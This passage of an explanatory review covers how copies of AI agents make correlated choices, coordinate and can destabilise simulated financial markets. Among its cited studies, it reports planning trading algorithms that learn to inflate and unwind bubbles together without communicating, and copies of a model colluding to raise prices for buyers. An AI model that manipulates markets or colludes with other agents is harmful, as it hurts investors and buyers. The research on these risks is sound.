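Sharing an identifier barely changed how often agents participated, but about nine in ten groups became unanimous, compared with about two in ten if agents had chosen independently. The researchers' breakdown of the error implies a correlation of about 0.90 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.85 for Gemini. At r = 0.9, the formula gives an error of 0.206, close to the observed 0.211. The error would have been lower, at 0.111, if nobody had ever participated. A third model, GPT-6 Luna, followed the identifier less closely, and only a third of its groups were unanimous.

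The identifiers created in the same millisecond caused a different problem. Some common types of identifier begin with the time of creation, so these four differed only in their later digits. All of them were low numbers, and nearly every agent participated. The formula assumes that agents participate at the right average rate, q. If they participate at rate p instead, the error grows by (p − q)², and this term accounted for over 95 per cent of the error here. The measured correlation was close to zero because agents that nearly always participate show almost no variation to correlate. A test for correlation alone would have missed that nearly all the agents were doing the same thing.

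Telling agents to randomise did not always stop them from all making the same choice. Ezaki and colleagues added an instruction to participate with probability 1/3, "at random and independently of the other agents". Groups that shared an identifier were still unanimous 61 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Sol and 69 per cent with Gemini. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better. In all 768 answers, across the three models, agents participated exactly when their number was below one third.

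Using different models might not help either. When GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models saw the same identifier, they made the same choice 91 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent if they had chosen independently. The researchers did not test groups that mixed models, and all their groups made a single artificial decision. When the prompt called the identifier a record's instead of the agent's, GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous only 59 per cent of the time, and Gemini agents mostly stopped participating.

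Such a group could do better than choosing independently. If exactly one agent in four participated, the error would be 0.007, and no agent could improve on it by changing only its own choice. But this requires the agents to take different roles. When Ezaki and colleagues numbered GPT-6 Sol agents from 1 to 4, agents 1 and 3 nearly always participated, agent 2 almost never did, and agent 4 did about a third of the time. The error was 0.075, slightly worse than for independent choices. The agents did not know how many others there were, so they could not have worked out the ideal division.

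### Copies that try to be different

Those agents had no direct instruction to match or avoid each other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why copies might choose alike. Primary monoculture is the similarity that exists when agents have no reason to match. Strategic monoculture is the change in that similarity when agents have a reason to match or differ.

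Researchers asked 16 language models and 301 people in the United States to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter. One group only had to give a valid answer, a second was rewarded for matching another participant's answer, and a third was rewarded for differing from it. The people could win real money, while the models were only told they would receive a reward.

| Who was paired | Nothing at stake | Matching paid | Differing paid |
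|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

*How often the two gave the same answer.*

The models responded to incentives in the right direction. When asked for a positive number with nothing at stake, they answered "1" about 6 per cent of the time, but this rose to 79 per cent when they were rewarded for matching. They were much better than people at giving matching answers and much worse at giving different ones.

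In theory, differing should be easier than matching. An agent that picks a letter at random will match its opponent only 1 time in 26 on average, however the opponent chooses. Two agents that want to match can't guarantee doing so more than 1 time in 26 unless they share some idea of which letter stands out. In their written reasoning, the models often recognised that they should pick something obscure. But two copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way can easily pick the same one, which is probably part of what happened.

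The models could differ more when told how. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, two copies matched only 12 per cent of the time. Increasing the randomness of the models' output also made copies differ more, but it made them worse at matching when that was the goal. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself lowered the match rate by only about 2 percentage points in tasks that rewarded differing.

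Models varied widely around these averages. When differing was rewarded, two copies of Gemma 3 27B still gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers collected these answers in November 2025, so newer models may do better. The effect of rewarding models for differing is smaller than it looks, because only the prompts with something at stake included an instruction to think thoroughly. Adding that instruction to the version with nothing at stake lowered agreement between copies to 45 per cent.

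Ballestero and colleagues use hiring to show how firms can gain when their AI agents use different information. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and each of two firms has places for a quarter of the applicants. Each firm's agent can score applicants from their CVs or from their reference letters, which are equally noisy. If both agents read the CVs, the firms compete for the same people, and 69 per cent of those they hire are highly productive. If one agent reads the letters instead, the share rises to 73 per cent at both firms. Reading the same source is therefore not an equilibrium, since either firm would gain by switching alone. But if two identical agents both notice this, they may both switch to the letters and again be reading the same source.

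### How many forecasters are ten copies worth?

Similar errors also limit how accurate a group of copies can be. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, so the price combines their beliefs. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental markets in which copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B traded on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

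The researchers measured how much information a group held by its effective number of forecasters, the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate. By the formula above, n forecasters with correlation r have the same expected error as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. In their main measurement the correlation was 0.70, so ten copies were worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4 forecasters. However many copies join, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.4.

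| Copies in the market | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1.00 | 70.2% |
| 5 | 0.635 | 1.41 | 67.6% |
| 10 | 0.655 | 1.45 | 68.0% |
| 20 | 0.684 | 1.43 | 66.0% |
| 40 | 0.668 | 1.48 | 69.6% |

The differences in accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance, so none of these markets did measurably better than one copy working alone. The effective number is only an approximation for a market, because it weights every forecaster equally, while richer traders influence a price more.

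Using different models helped somewhat. Across four families of small models, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The lower correlation raises the effective number of independent forecasters in a group of ten from 1.4 to 2.2.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rated highly. In a 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75, which lowers the effective number for ten copies from 1.9 to 1.3. It also raised the accuracy of a single copy from 68 to 78 per cent, so a developer who tests one copy at a time would see the improvement but not the increased correlation.

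### Similar compared with what?

A correlation between forecasters' errors does not by itself show that a shared model caused it, because some questions are harder for everyone. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and each forecaster gets them wrong 10 per cent of the time, while the other half are hard and each forecaster gets them wrong 70 per cent of the time. Even if two forecasters answer each question independently, their errors will have a correlation of 0.375 across the whole test. Ten such forecasters would count as only 2.3 effective forecasters.

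*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that every claim of monoculture depends on a baseline, an assumption about how often independent models would agree. Earlier studies accounted for accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, independent answers would both be right or both be wrong with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Jo and colleagues also accounted for how hard each question was. They applied this baseline to 72 language models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and to a second set of 451 models. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

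The choice of models also matters, because researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in a sample fails a question because of the same flaw, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation appeared as the researchers added models from other developers. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of right and wrong answers look independent.

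This objection applies most strongly to exact copies. Once the prompt is fixed, separate runs of one model should in principle be independent, so all the correlation in Begin and colleagues' markets could come from questions that lead every copy towards the same answer. We can call such questions hard or the model flawed, depending on the baseline. In either case, the market gives the wrong answer, and adding more copies does not correct it.

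The objection does change the estimate of how much of the problem a different crowd would avoid. Comparisons that hold the task constant are the best guide. In Begin and colleagues' study, copies and mixed pairs answered the same questions, so general difficulty cannot explain why the correlation was 0.68 for copies and 0.40 for mixed pairs. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, the same model faced the same task with either shared or separate identifiers, so the experiment includes its own baseline. Ballestero and colleagues compared models with people from one country, and a more varied group of people might have agreed even less.

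### When copies can count on each other

Similarity can help agents that would benefit from acting alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that include themselves in their model of the world. Such an agent learns from its own actions as well as from what it observes. If it believes another agent works in a similar way, its own choice is evidence about what the other will do.

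In one example, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. But two exact copies with the same information will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1. An agent that reasons this way cooperates.

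The similarity need not be perfect. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability c, it expects 2c from cooperating and c + 3(1 − c), or 3 − 2c, from defecting. Cooperating is better if c is above 3/4.

In an embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best for itself, given the real similarities between agents. Unlike Nash equilibrium, this takes into account what a change in one agent's action would reveal about others that reason alike. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs about these similarities, which may be wrong. Meulemans and colleagues proved that their idealised agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the condition that Kalai and Lehrer used. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium.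 They do not need to read each other's code, as they would in a program equilibrium.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is rational. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, which here is cooperating. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only what its choice would cause. An agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice, and if the copy has already answered, defecting still earns 1 more. Meulemans and colleagues favour the evidential view, partly because agents that take similarity into account predict the world at least as well on average. This supports using similarity to make predictions, but a causal reasoner can predict that its copy will do whatever it does and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate.

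The stability of an embedded equilibrium also depends on the participants remaining similar. If the owner of one copy replaced it with a program that always defects, that program would earn 3 and the remaining copy would earn 0 until the copy lowered its estimate of c below 3/4.

Cooperation between copies can harm everyone else. If the two growers who shared a market were copies, each would compare only outcomes in which both bring the same amount. Each would choose 3 tonnes instead of 4, which would raise the price buyers pay from 4 to 6. They could keep it there without threatening to punish each other.

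Language models sometimes reason in this way. When Ezaki and colleagues gave Gemini no identifier, it never participated. Its reasoning summaries often included the argument that identical agents would choose alike, so it was better for none to participate (an error of 0.111) than for all to participate (0.444). This argument is sound if the agents cannot randomise. If they can, four copies that each participate independently with probability 5/18 would have an error of 0.053.

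### A test of copies in pairs and teams

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well copies of a model coordinate without communication or any record of past play. They told each of 13 models that it was playing against copies of itself, and scored the players' combined payoff. A score of 1 is the best possible total, 0 is the total in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible total.

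In two-player games, the two frontier models scored above 0 in almost all cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best total in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best total in four types, but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. The scores of the 11 smaller open models varied widely and depended more on the type of game than on model size.

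A model can score above 0 without reasoning about copies. In some of the games, the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so ordinary players could reach it too. The prisoner's dilemma is a clearer test because its best outcome is not an equilibrium. With the payoffs above, two players who each cooperate with probability p earn 1 + p on average, so their score is p. Most of the open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. The study used different payoffs, but those scores correspond roughly to cooperating 20 to 65 per cent of the time, a range that includes the human average. Affonso also found that some models cooperate readily with any partner. Sinishaw and colleagues did not compare these results with games in which the models expected a different opponent, so we cannot tell from the scores how much of the cooperation came from knowing that the other player was a copy.

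Games that reward players for choosing differently from each other were the hardest for the open models, and several scored below −0.5. In the simplest such game, two players earn 1 each if they choose different options and nothing otherwise, so a score that low would mean they made the same choice more than three-quarters of the time. The frontier models did much better, but it is unclear how. The researchers say they ran the copies as players 1 and 2, which would let the copies take different roles if the prompts included those numbers. But the researchers also write that the copies had no player number to use.

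Coordination was much weaker in games between two teams, with four to six agents in all. When each agent had two possible actions, eight of the 11 open models scored below 0 in three of the six types of game. With three actions, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type. The exception was a game in which each team had to reach a target number of participants, where most scores stayed near or above 0.

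Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an agent with one partner has to predict only one other choice, while an agent on a team has to predict how several others will split between the options. Uncertainty also grows with the number of counterparts. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of reasoning as the agent does, the chance that five all do is only 59 per cent. However, the team games also had different rules from the two-player games, so the number of agents may not be the only cause. Because of the cost, the researchers did not run the two frontier models in teams, so it is unknown whether their advantage would last in larger groups.

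The scoring method also leaves out the problem that Ezaki and colleagues found. Agents in the team games gave a probability for each action, and the researchers calculated the expected payoff as if each agent then chose independently. If the agents had to act and based their choices on a shared identifier, they could state ideal probabilities and still all choose the same option.

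## How do shocks spread among AI agents in finance?

Agents that all make the same choice can do particular damage in finance, because when some sell, the assets the others still hold lose value, which gives them more reason to sell too. In March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. Each request made sense for the depositor, but together they forced the bank to sell assets faster and helped push it towards failure (Fu, Xu and Ren, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, 2026).

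### A bank run as one of two equilibria

A bank lets depositors take out their money at any time, but lends most of it for years. In 1983, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that this puts depositors in a game with a good and a bad equilibrium. If depositors all expect each other to stay, each does best to stay and earn interest. If they all expect each other to withdraw, each does best to withdraw first, because the bank will have to sell its loans cheaply and may run out of money. Depositors can move from one equilibrium to the other without any change in the loans.

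Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, use a model of a mutual fund with the same structure. Suppose ten investors each own a share worth 1, and five of them are free to redeem early. Anyone who redeems receives 1, but hurried sales are costly, so the fund must sell assets worth 1.5 to pay for each redemption. The assets it keeps then grow by a factor G. If n investors redeem, each one who waits receives

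G × (10 − 1.5n)/(10 − n).

| Others who redeem | Payoff from waiting, G = 1.3 | Payoff from waiting, G = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Average of the five rows | 1.11 | 0.94 |

In both columns, waiting is best if nobody else redeems, and redeeming is best if all four others do. The same is true for any G between 1 and 1.5, so the fund has two equilibria throughout that range. Whatever the others do, redeeming is best when G is below 1 and waiting is best when G is above 1.5.

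Theorists sometimes say that a "sunspot" determines which equilibrium occurs. A sunspot is an event that matters only because everyone sees it and expects the others to react. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that a supervisor cannot measure a sunspot or test a bank against one.

### How small differences in information decide the outcome

The theory of global games gives a more useful answer by assuming that investors do not know G exactly and that each has a private estimate with a small error. An investor whose estimate is just below 1 will redeem whatever the others do. One whose estimate is just above 1 knows that some of the others probably have estimates below 1 and will redeem, so it redeems too. The same reasoning then applies to successively higher estimates, while the opposite reasoning applies to successively lower estimates starting from 1.5.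 The two meet at a single cut-off, below which investors redeem.

An investor whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off cannot tell whether it is more or less optimistic than the others, so it treats every number of other redemptions, from none to four, as equally likely. Waiting then pays 0.854G on average, which equals 1 when G is 1.17. Investors redeem if their estimate is below 1.17 and wait if it is above. The fund therefore survives when G is 1.3 and suffers a run when G is 1.1, even though at 1.1 every investor would have earned more if all had waited.

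Small private errors thus turn two possible outcomes into one predictable outcome. Rajan and Ruaño point out that the prediction depends on knowing what information people receive and how noisy it is. In a modern run, some of that information comes from what other depositors post during the run.

### Sharper signals, shared sources and speed

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) used a global game to study how AI could change financial crises through sharper signals, common sources of information and speed that rewards moving first. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reports that they concluded AI makes crises faster and more severe. The fund example suggests that each of these changes can also steady a market in some circumstances.

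More accurate estimates help a healthy fund and hurt a slightly weaker one. Suppose investors' estimates of G can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. At G = 1.19, 40 per cent of investors will estimate G to be below the cut-off and redeem by mistake. If AI reduces the largest error to 0.01, none of them will. At G = 1.15, the same improvement raises redemptions from 60 to 100 per cent. Redemptions therefore change more abruptly around the cut-off when investors have better information.

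If all investors rely on one forecast from one model, and know that they do, they no longer have the differences in private information that produced a single cut-off. Both equilibria become possible again for any G between 1 and 1.5. A common source can still stabilize the fund if it gives everyone a reason to expect the others to stay, as a credible government guarantee does. But a false alarm from a common source is dangerous because it reaches everyone at once.

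Fast trading steadies a market when traders profit by correcting wrong prices. If a price falls below an asset's true value, the first buyers gain the most, and their purchases stop the fall. But speed can worsen a bank run, because the first depositors to withdraw are paid in full and those who stay bear the losses from the bank's hurried asset sales. An agent that stops to check a rumour can therefore lose more than one that acts on it, and when agents withdraw quickly, the bank or its supervisor has less time to show that the rumour is false.

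The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-known example of automated feedback. A fund company's program was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to the US regulators' report, high-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers wanted to keep the contracts. Prices steadied after the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The program followed a simple rule and made no forecasts, so this kind of feedback does not require advanced AI.

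### Thirty investors in a fund

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) replaced the investors in their fund model with AI agents, first 30 Q-learning algorithms and then language models. When there was a risk that the fund would pay nothing, all the Q-learning investors redeemed, even in strong economic conditions. The language models never redeemed in strong conditions, but behaved unpredictably in intermediate ones.

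The Q-learning result comes from the same bias that made trading algorithms stop placing large orders after a bad day. In the fund, each default makes an algorithm less likely to wait. The bias raised the traders' profits, but it leaves all the fund's investors worse off. If conditions are strong enough that waiting earns more whatever the others do, each investor could gain by waiting alone, so this mass redemption is not an equilibrium, as a bank run would be. It happens because none of the algorithms has learned that waiting earns more.

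The language models' problem was closer to the one in the theory. In the range with two equilibria, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, because the prompt gave them no reason to prefer one belief. As a result, some redeemed and others stayed. When Anand and colleagues gave each model its own slightly noisy estimate of economic conditions, the models' beliefs became more alike and they took the same action, as global-games theory predicts. The Q-learning algorithms did not respond to these estimates.

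Agreement makes the outcome more predictable, but it does not always make the fund safer. In the ten-investor example, investors with private estimates all redeem at G = 1.1, whereas a divided group would leave at least some money in the fund. The 2025 draft reports that when the cost of selling assets was moderate, language models redeemed almost only when doing so was efficient. When the cost was severe, every model tested failed to coordinate over part of the intermediate range.

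Language models may be less prone than people to information cascades, in which people ignore their own information and copy those who acted before them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a study in which Hansen and Lee took a herding experiment first run on financial professionals and repeated it with language models. The models followed their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. Cascades appeared in at most 9 per cent of the models' decisions and about 20 per cent of the professionals'. Such models would be less likely to spread a panic by imitation, but they could still all react the same way to the same news.

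### Bank runs, maturing debts and crowdfunding

Fu and colleagues tested language models in three financial situations, using a simulation called FRAIL:

- In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays them from its cash first, and then by selling assets at a discount.
- In debt rollover, eight creditors have lent to a borrower whose assets pay out later than its debts fall due. The loans mature in four waves over seven rounds, and each creditor then either demands repayment or renews for another round.
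- In crowdfunding, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14 within nine rounds. If it falls short, they get their pledges back.

At first, agents could not communicate. Each agent knew its own position and saw the overall finances one round late. All the agents in an episode ran on the same model, one of seven from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax families. The researchers ran five episodes per model in each situation.

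The bank failed in 77 per cent of episodes and the borrower defaulted in 83 per cent, although both would have survived if the agents had left their money in. The crowdfunding project failed to launch in only 23 per cent, probably because a backer who hesitates does no lasting damage. A model that did well in one situation could do badly in another. With DeepSeek, the bank survived all five episodes but the borrower defaulted in all five. With Claude Sonnet, the bank always failed but the borrower survived three times.

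Fu and colleagues then let agents make three kinds of promises, which the software enforced. In a paid commitment, the bank, borrower or founder offered agents money to stay, payable only if the bank, loan or project succeeded. In an unpaid agreement, the bank, borrower or founder asked agents to stay without payment, and they could leave after one round's notice. In a coalition, the depositors, creditors or backers organised themselves. Members could see how much the others had committed and vote to show outsiders the total. They had to give notice before leaving and could not rejoin.

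| Episodes ending in failure | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

*35 episodes for each figure.*

Fu and colleagues conclude that communication works better than payment, partly because promised payments add to what the bank or borrower owes. Communication did better on their measure of total welfare, but paid commitments produced the fewest failures in crowdfunding. Results also differed sharply between models. With coalitions, the bank survived only one of the ten episodes run with the two GPT models, but all 25 run with the five models from other developers. A depositor coalition may therefore do little to protect a bank if its depositors' agents won't join the coalition, or if they keep withdrawing anyway.

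Timing seemed important. Of the 29 defaults without commitments, 26 happened before any of the borrower's assets had matured. In episodes where agents committed more than 45 per cent of the funds within three rounds, 82 per cent succeeded, compared with 37 per cent where they committed 10 per cent or less. Early commitments could have reassured the other agents, as Fu and colleagues argue. But models willing to commit early may also have been less inclined to withdraw anyway, and the two explanations cannot be separated using this comparison.

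The way agents gave their answers probably also contributed to the failures. Each agent stated a probability of withdrawing, and the software drew its action at random. A depositor that states 5 per cent in each of 12 rounds has a 46 per cent chance of withdrawing at some point. In a bank of 15 such depositors, about seven would withdraw even though all of them were nearly certain they wanted to stay. An enforced commitment overrides the random draw, so some of the improvement may come from preventing accidental withdrawals rather than building confidence.

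The failure rates are also not estimates of how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues chose financial conditions under which coordinated agents would succeed comfortably and uncoordinated ones would probably fail. When they made conditions more favourable for four of the models, the bank still survived only three of 20 episodes without commitments. That suggests the result does not depend on the exact conditions chosen, although the four did not include DeepSeek, the only model whose bank had always survived. Five episodes per model are also little evidence about any one of them, and the study did not mix models or include human depositors.

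### Runs that spread from bank to bank

Rajan and Ruaño studied how panic spreads through a social network. Their simulated depositors differ in risk tolerance and in how much they rely on a bank's finances rather than on what others say. A language model decides whether each depositor withdraws and can write a post for that depositor's contacts. They based the network on Twitter activity in March 2023. Closer connections between a bank's depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same. This result came from simulations across 4,900 combinations of settings and random starts, together with full language-model simulations.

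In the model, the risk of banks failing through contagion rose sharply once the rate at which information spilled over from one bank to another reached about 0.10. Depositor overlap between banks and network connections also amplified each other's effects, so two links that each seemed harmless could be dangerous together. In a scenario based on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a regional bank, the model reproduced the order in which the banks failed and predicted much higher withdrawals among uninsured depositors.

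Rajan and Ruaño use the language model to imitate people, and they checked its behaviour against a laboratory experiment with human subjects. Their results are therefore better evidence about human bank runs than about depositors who delegate to AI agents. The network could still matter for those depositors if their agents read the same posts, but an agent might trust the posts much less than its owner would.

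### Automated advice for millions of clients

A bank run starts with depositors' beliefs about other depositors, but automated investors can also sell together because their risk rules react to the same event. In October 1987, portfolio insurance, which used formulas to sell shares as prices fell, covered $60 billion to $90 billion of equities. Kohli uses a model to examine whether AI wealth managers could have a similar effect.

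In the model, each client has an agent that forms views about 20 stocks, adjusts the client's portfolio and checks its risk every day. Half the agents reduce their holdings when markets become more volatile. Three in ten halve their holdings once the client has lost more than 15 per cent. The stocks' underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades push prices away from the levels those returns imply.

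Kohli assumed that one provider's model serves 80.5 per cent of clients, which was the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026. By the correlation formula for shared models, the agents' views are then equivalent to those of only about two independent investors. Yet using fewer models did not increase market-wide selling. A model's views are mainly about which stocks to prefer, so its agents crowd into buying some stocks and selling others, and the effects mostly cancel out across the market.

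Market-wide selling came from the automatic risk rules and from agents that traded immediately. Kohli found that when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, they would cause a five-day fall of more than 0.6 per cent in only 1 per cent of periods. This threshold rose to 1.4 per cent when they managed 5 per cent of the market and 2.2 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. It was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as high as with an automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client monthly, on different days for different clients.

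This selling could cause more selling. If each fall of 1 per cent triggers sales that lower prices by another κ per cent, the total fall is 1 + κ + κ² + …, or 1/(1 − κ) per cent. At κ = 0.5 the original fall doubles, and at 0.95 it becomes 20 times as large. But even in a harsher version of the market, where all agents had automatic selling rules and prices reacted more strongly, Kohli's estimate of κ reached only 0.06. A warning index based on the size of the agents' trades was just as accurate without κ. Most of the damage in this model therefore seems to come from agents selling at the same time, and little from one round of sales triggering the next. However, the estimate averages over calm and turbulent days, so feedback could be stronger in a crisis.

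Reliance on one provider mattered when a single model received false information. A pessimistic error lasting five days lowered the market by up to 1.05 per cent when it affected the dominant provider, and by 0.19 per cent when it affected one of ten equal providers. When the same error reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 per cent regardless of how clients were divided among them. The main finding about concentration therefore depends on the assumption that models usually disagree about individual stocks. If a widely used model became too pessimistic about the whole market, concentration would increase the selling. The agents are equations with random views, not language models, so the results don't show whether real models make that kind of mistake.

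Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40 per cent, by another 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they made the final low about 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and started buying again before the bottom. The same rules can therefore worsen a sudden shock and soften a prolonged one. Varying the levels at which the rules trigger, spreading sales over several days and limiting the agents' share of trading together reduced the extreme five-day fall by 63 per cent. Dividing clients among more providers had almost no effect on it.

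### Agents that plan a bubble

None of Kohli's agents tries to move the market, but some AI traders could profit from doing so. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), planning algorithms consider how today's trades will change future prices. They trade alongside positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

Suppose an asset is worth 100 and each share bought or sold moves its price by 1. Two speculators each buy five shares, which lifts the price to 110 at an average cost of 105. Feedback investors see the rise and buy ten more, taking the price to 120. The speculators then sell their ten shares at an average of 115, a profit of 10 per share. If nobody had followed them, they would have sold at an average of 105 and gained nothing.

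This plan is hard to sustain. If one speculator sells first, it receives an average of 117.5 per share and the other receives 112.5. Each therefore has an incentive to sell first, even though both may have gained by planning to sell together. Punishing a speculator that breaks the plan is also difficult if no large bubble has formed. Dou nevertheless reports that algorithms with a planning module learned to create bubbles and unwind them together without communicating. They settled on these destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. Goldstein (2026), a co-author of the research, adds in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that algorithms that only react to past results did not behave this way, so better planning made the simulated market less stable.

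After a pilot study with hourly cryptocurrency prices, Zheng (2026) trained separate algorithms to act as manipulators, herd-followers and rational traders in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*. Herd-followers caused the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulators caused the fewest but most persistent. Zheng gave these algorithms their goals, whereas Dou's speculators discovered manipulation while pursuing profit. The Bank of England's financial policy committee has warned of this second possibility, arguing that trading agents might learn that volatility is profitable and deliberately cause it, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*.

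### Real markets have brakes and human traders

Goldstein considers experiments with AI traders quite credible because the algorithms, unlike people, cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That removes one common objection to experiments, but the simulated market may still be unrealistic. An algorithm that learns to exploit feedback investors will have less success if those investors learn to stop following it. FRAIL's bank raises cash by selling assets, whereas a real bank may also be able to borrow from a central bank, and many real depositors have insurance. Simulations are most useful for comparing two versions of the same market, such as one with private signals and one without. They are much less reliable for forecasting how often crises will happen.

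Researchers can directly test one real-world safeguard, the circuit breaker, which halts trading after a large fall. Kohli's market stops further selling by agents once the index has fallen 7 per cent in a day. In the harshest version, this halt occurred on 0.32 per cent of days, but the agents' usual effect was far too small to trigger it. Whether a halt helps also depends on why agents are selling. It gives an agent reacting to a rumour time to receive better information, but it does not help a Q-learning investor that has learned from past losses to redeem in all conditions. An agent that expects a halt may also sell sooner to avoid being caught in it.

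Human traders can stop a fall in prices if they have money to invest and recognise that prices are too low. Goldstein expects them to remain in the market because they have sources of information that algorithms lack. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, is less confident that they will be able to interpret prices, because AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to predict the agents. Brunnermeier therefore calls for separate market segments that preserve a human fallback. These would give investors somewhere else to trade during a crisis, but their prices would be useful only if enough capital and experienced traders had stayed there beforehand.

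## Can contracts, mediators and shared rules make AI populations stable?

A human fallback helps only after something has gone wrong. Other remedies change how agents behave from the start. Enforced promises kept more depositors from leaving a simulated bank, training taught sellers to hold their prices, and high exploration rates let some kinds of learning settle. Programs can also show others the exact rule by which they will act, which people cannot do.

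### Programs that read each other

In a program equilibrium, players submit programs that read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in 2004, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the standard example, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, back to 1984.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, they are in equilibrium, because a player who switched to any other program would face defection and earn at most 1 instead of 2. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

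The identity test is brittle because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, the program defects against a copy of itself that differs only by an added comment. If two firms wrote the same rule separately, their code would almost never match character for character.

A sturdier program looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Nobody can exploit this program, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. Two copies of it will cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. "Both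 copies cooperate" is such a statement, because a proof of it would make both cooperate.

A program's default action when it finds no proof also matters. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) paired this suspicious program with a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit the suspicious program, it must be the one that defects, and the trusting program earns 0.

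A program can also simulate its counterpart. If both do so, each simulation starts another and neither ever decides. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019: cooperate outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise copy what the other program does when it faces this one. Chance then ends the chain after 1/ε runs on average. Two such programs always cooperate, because the last one in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies it. A counterpart that cooperates with probability c earns

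1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)c,

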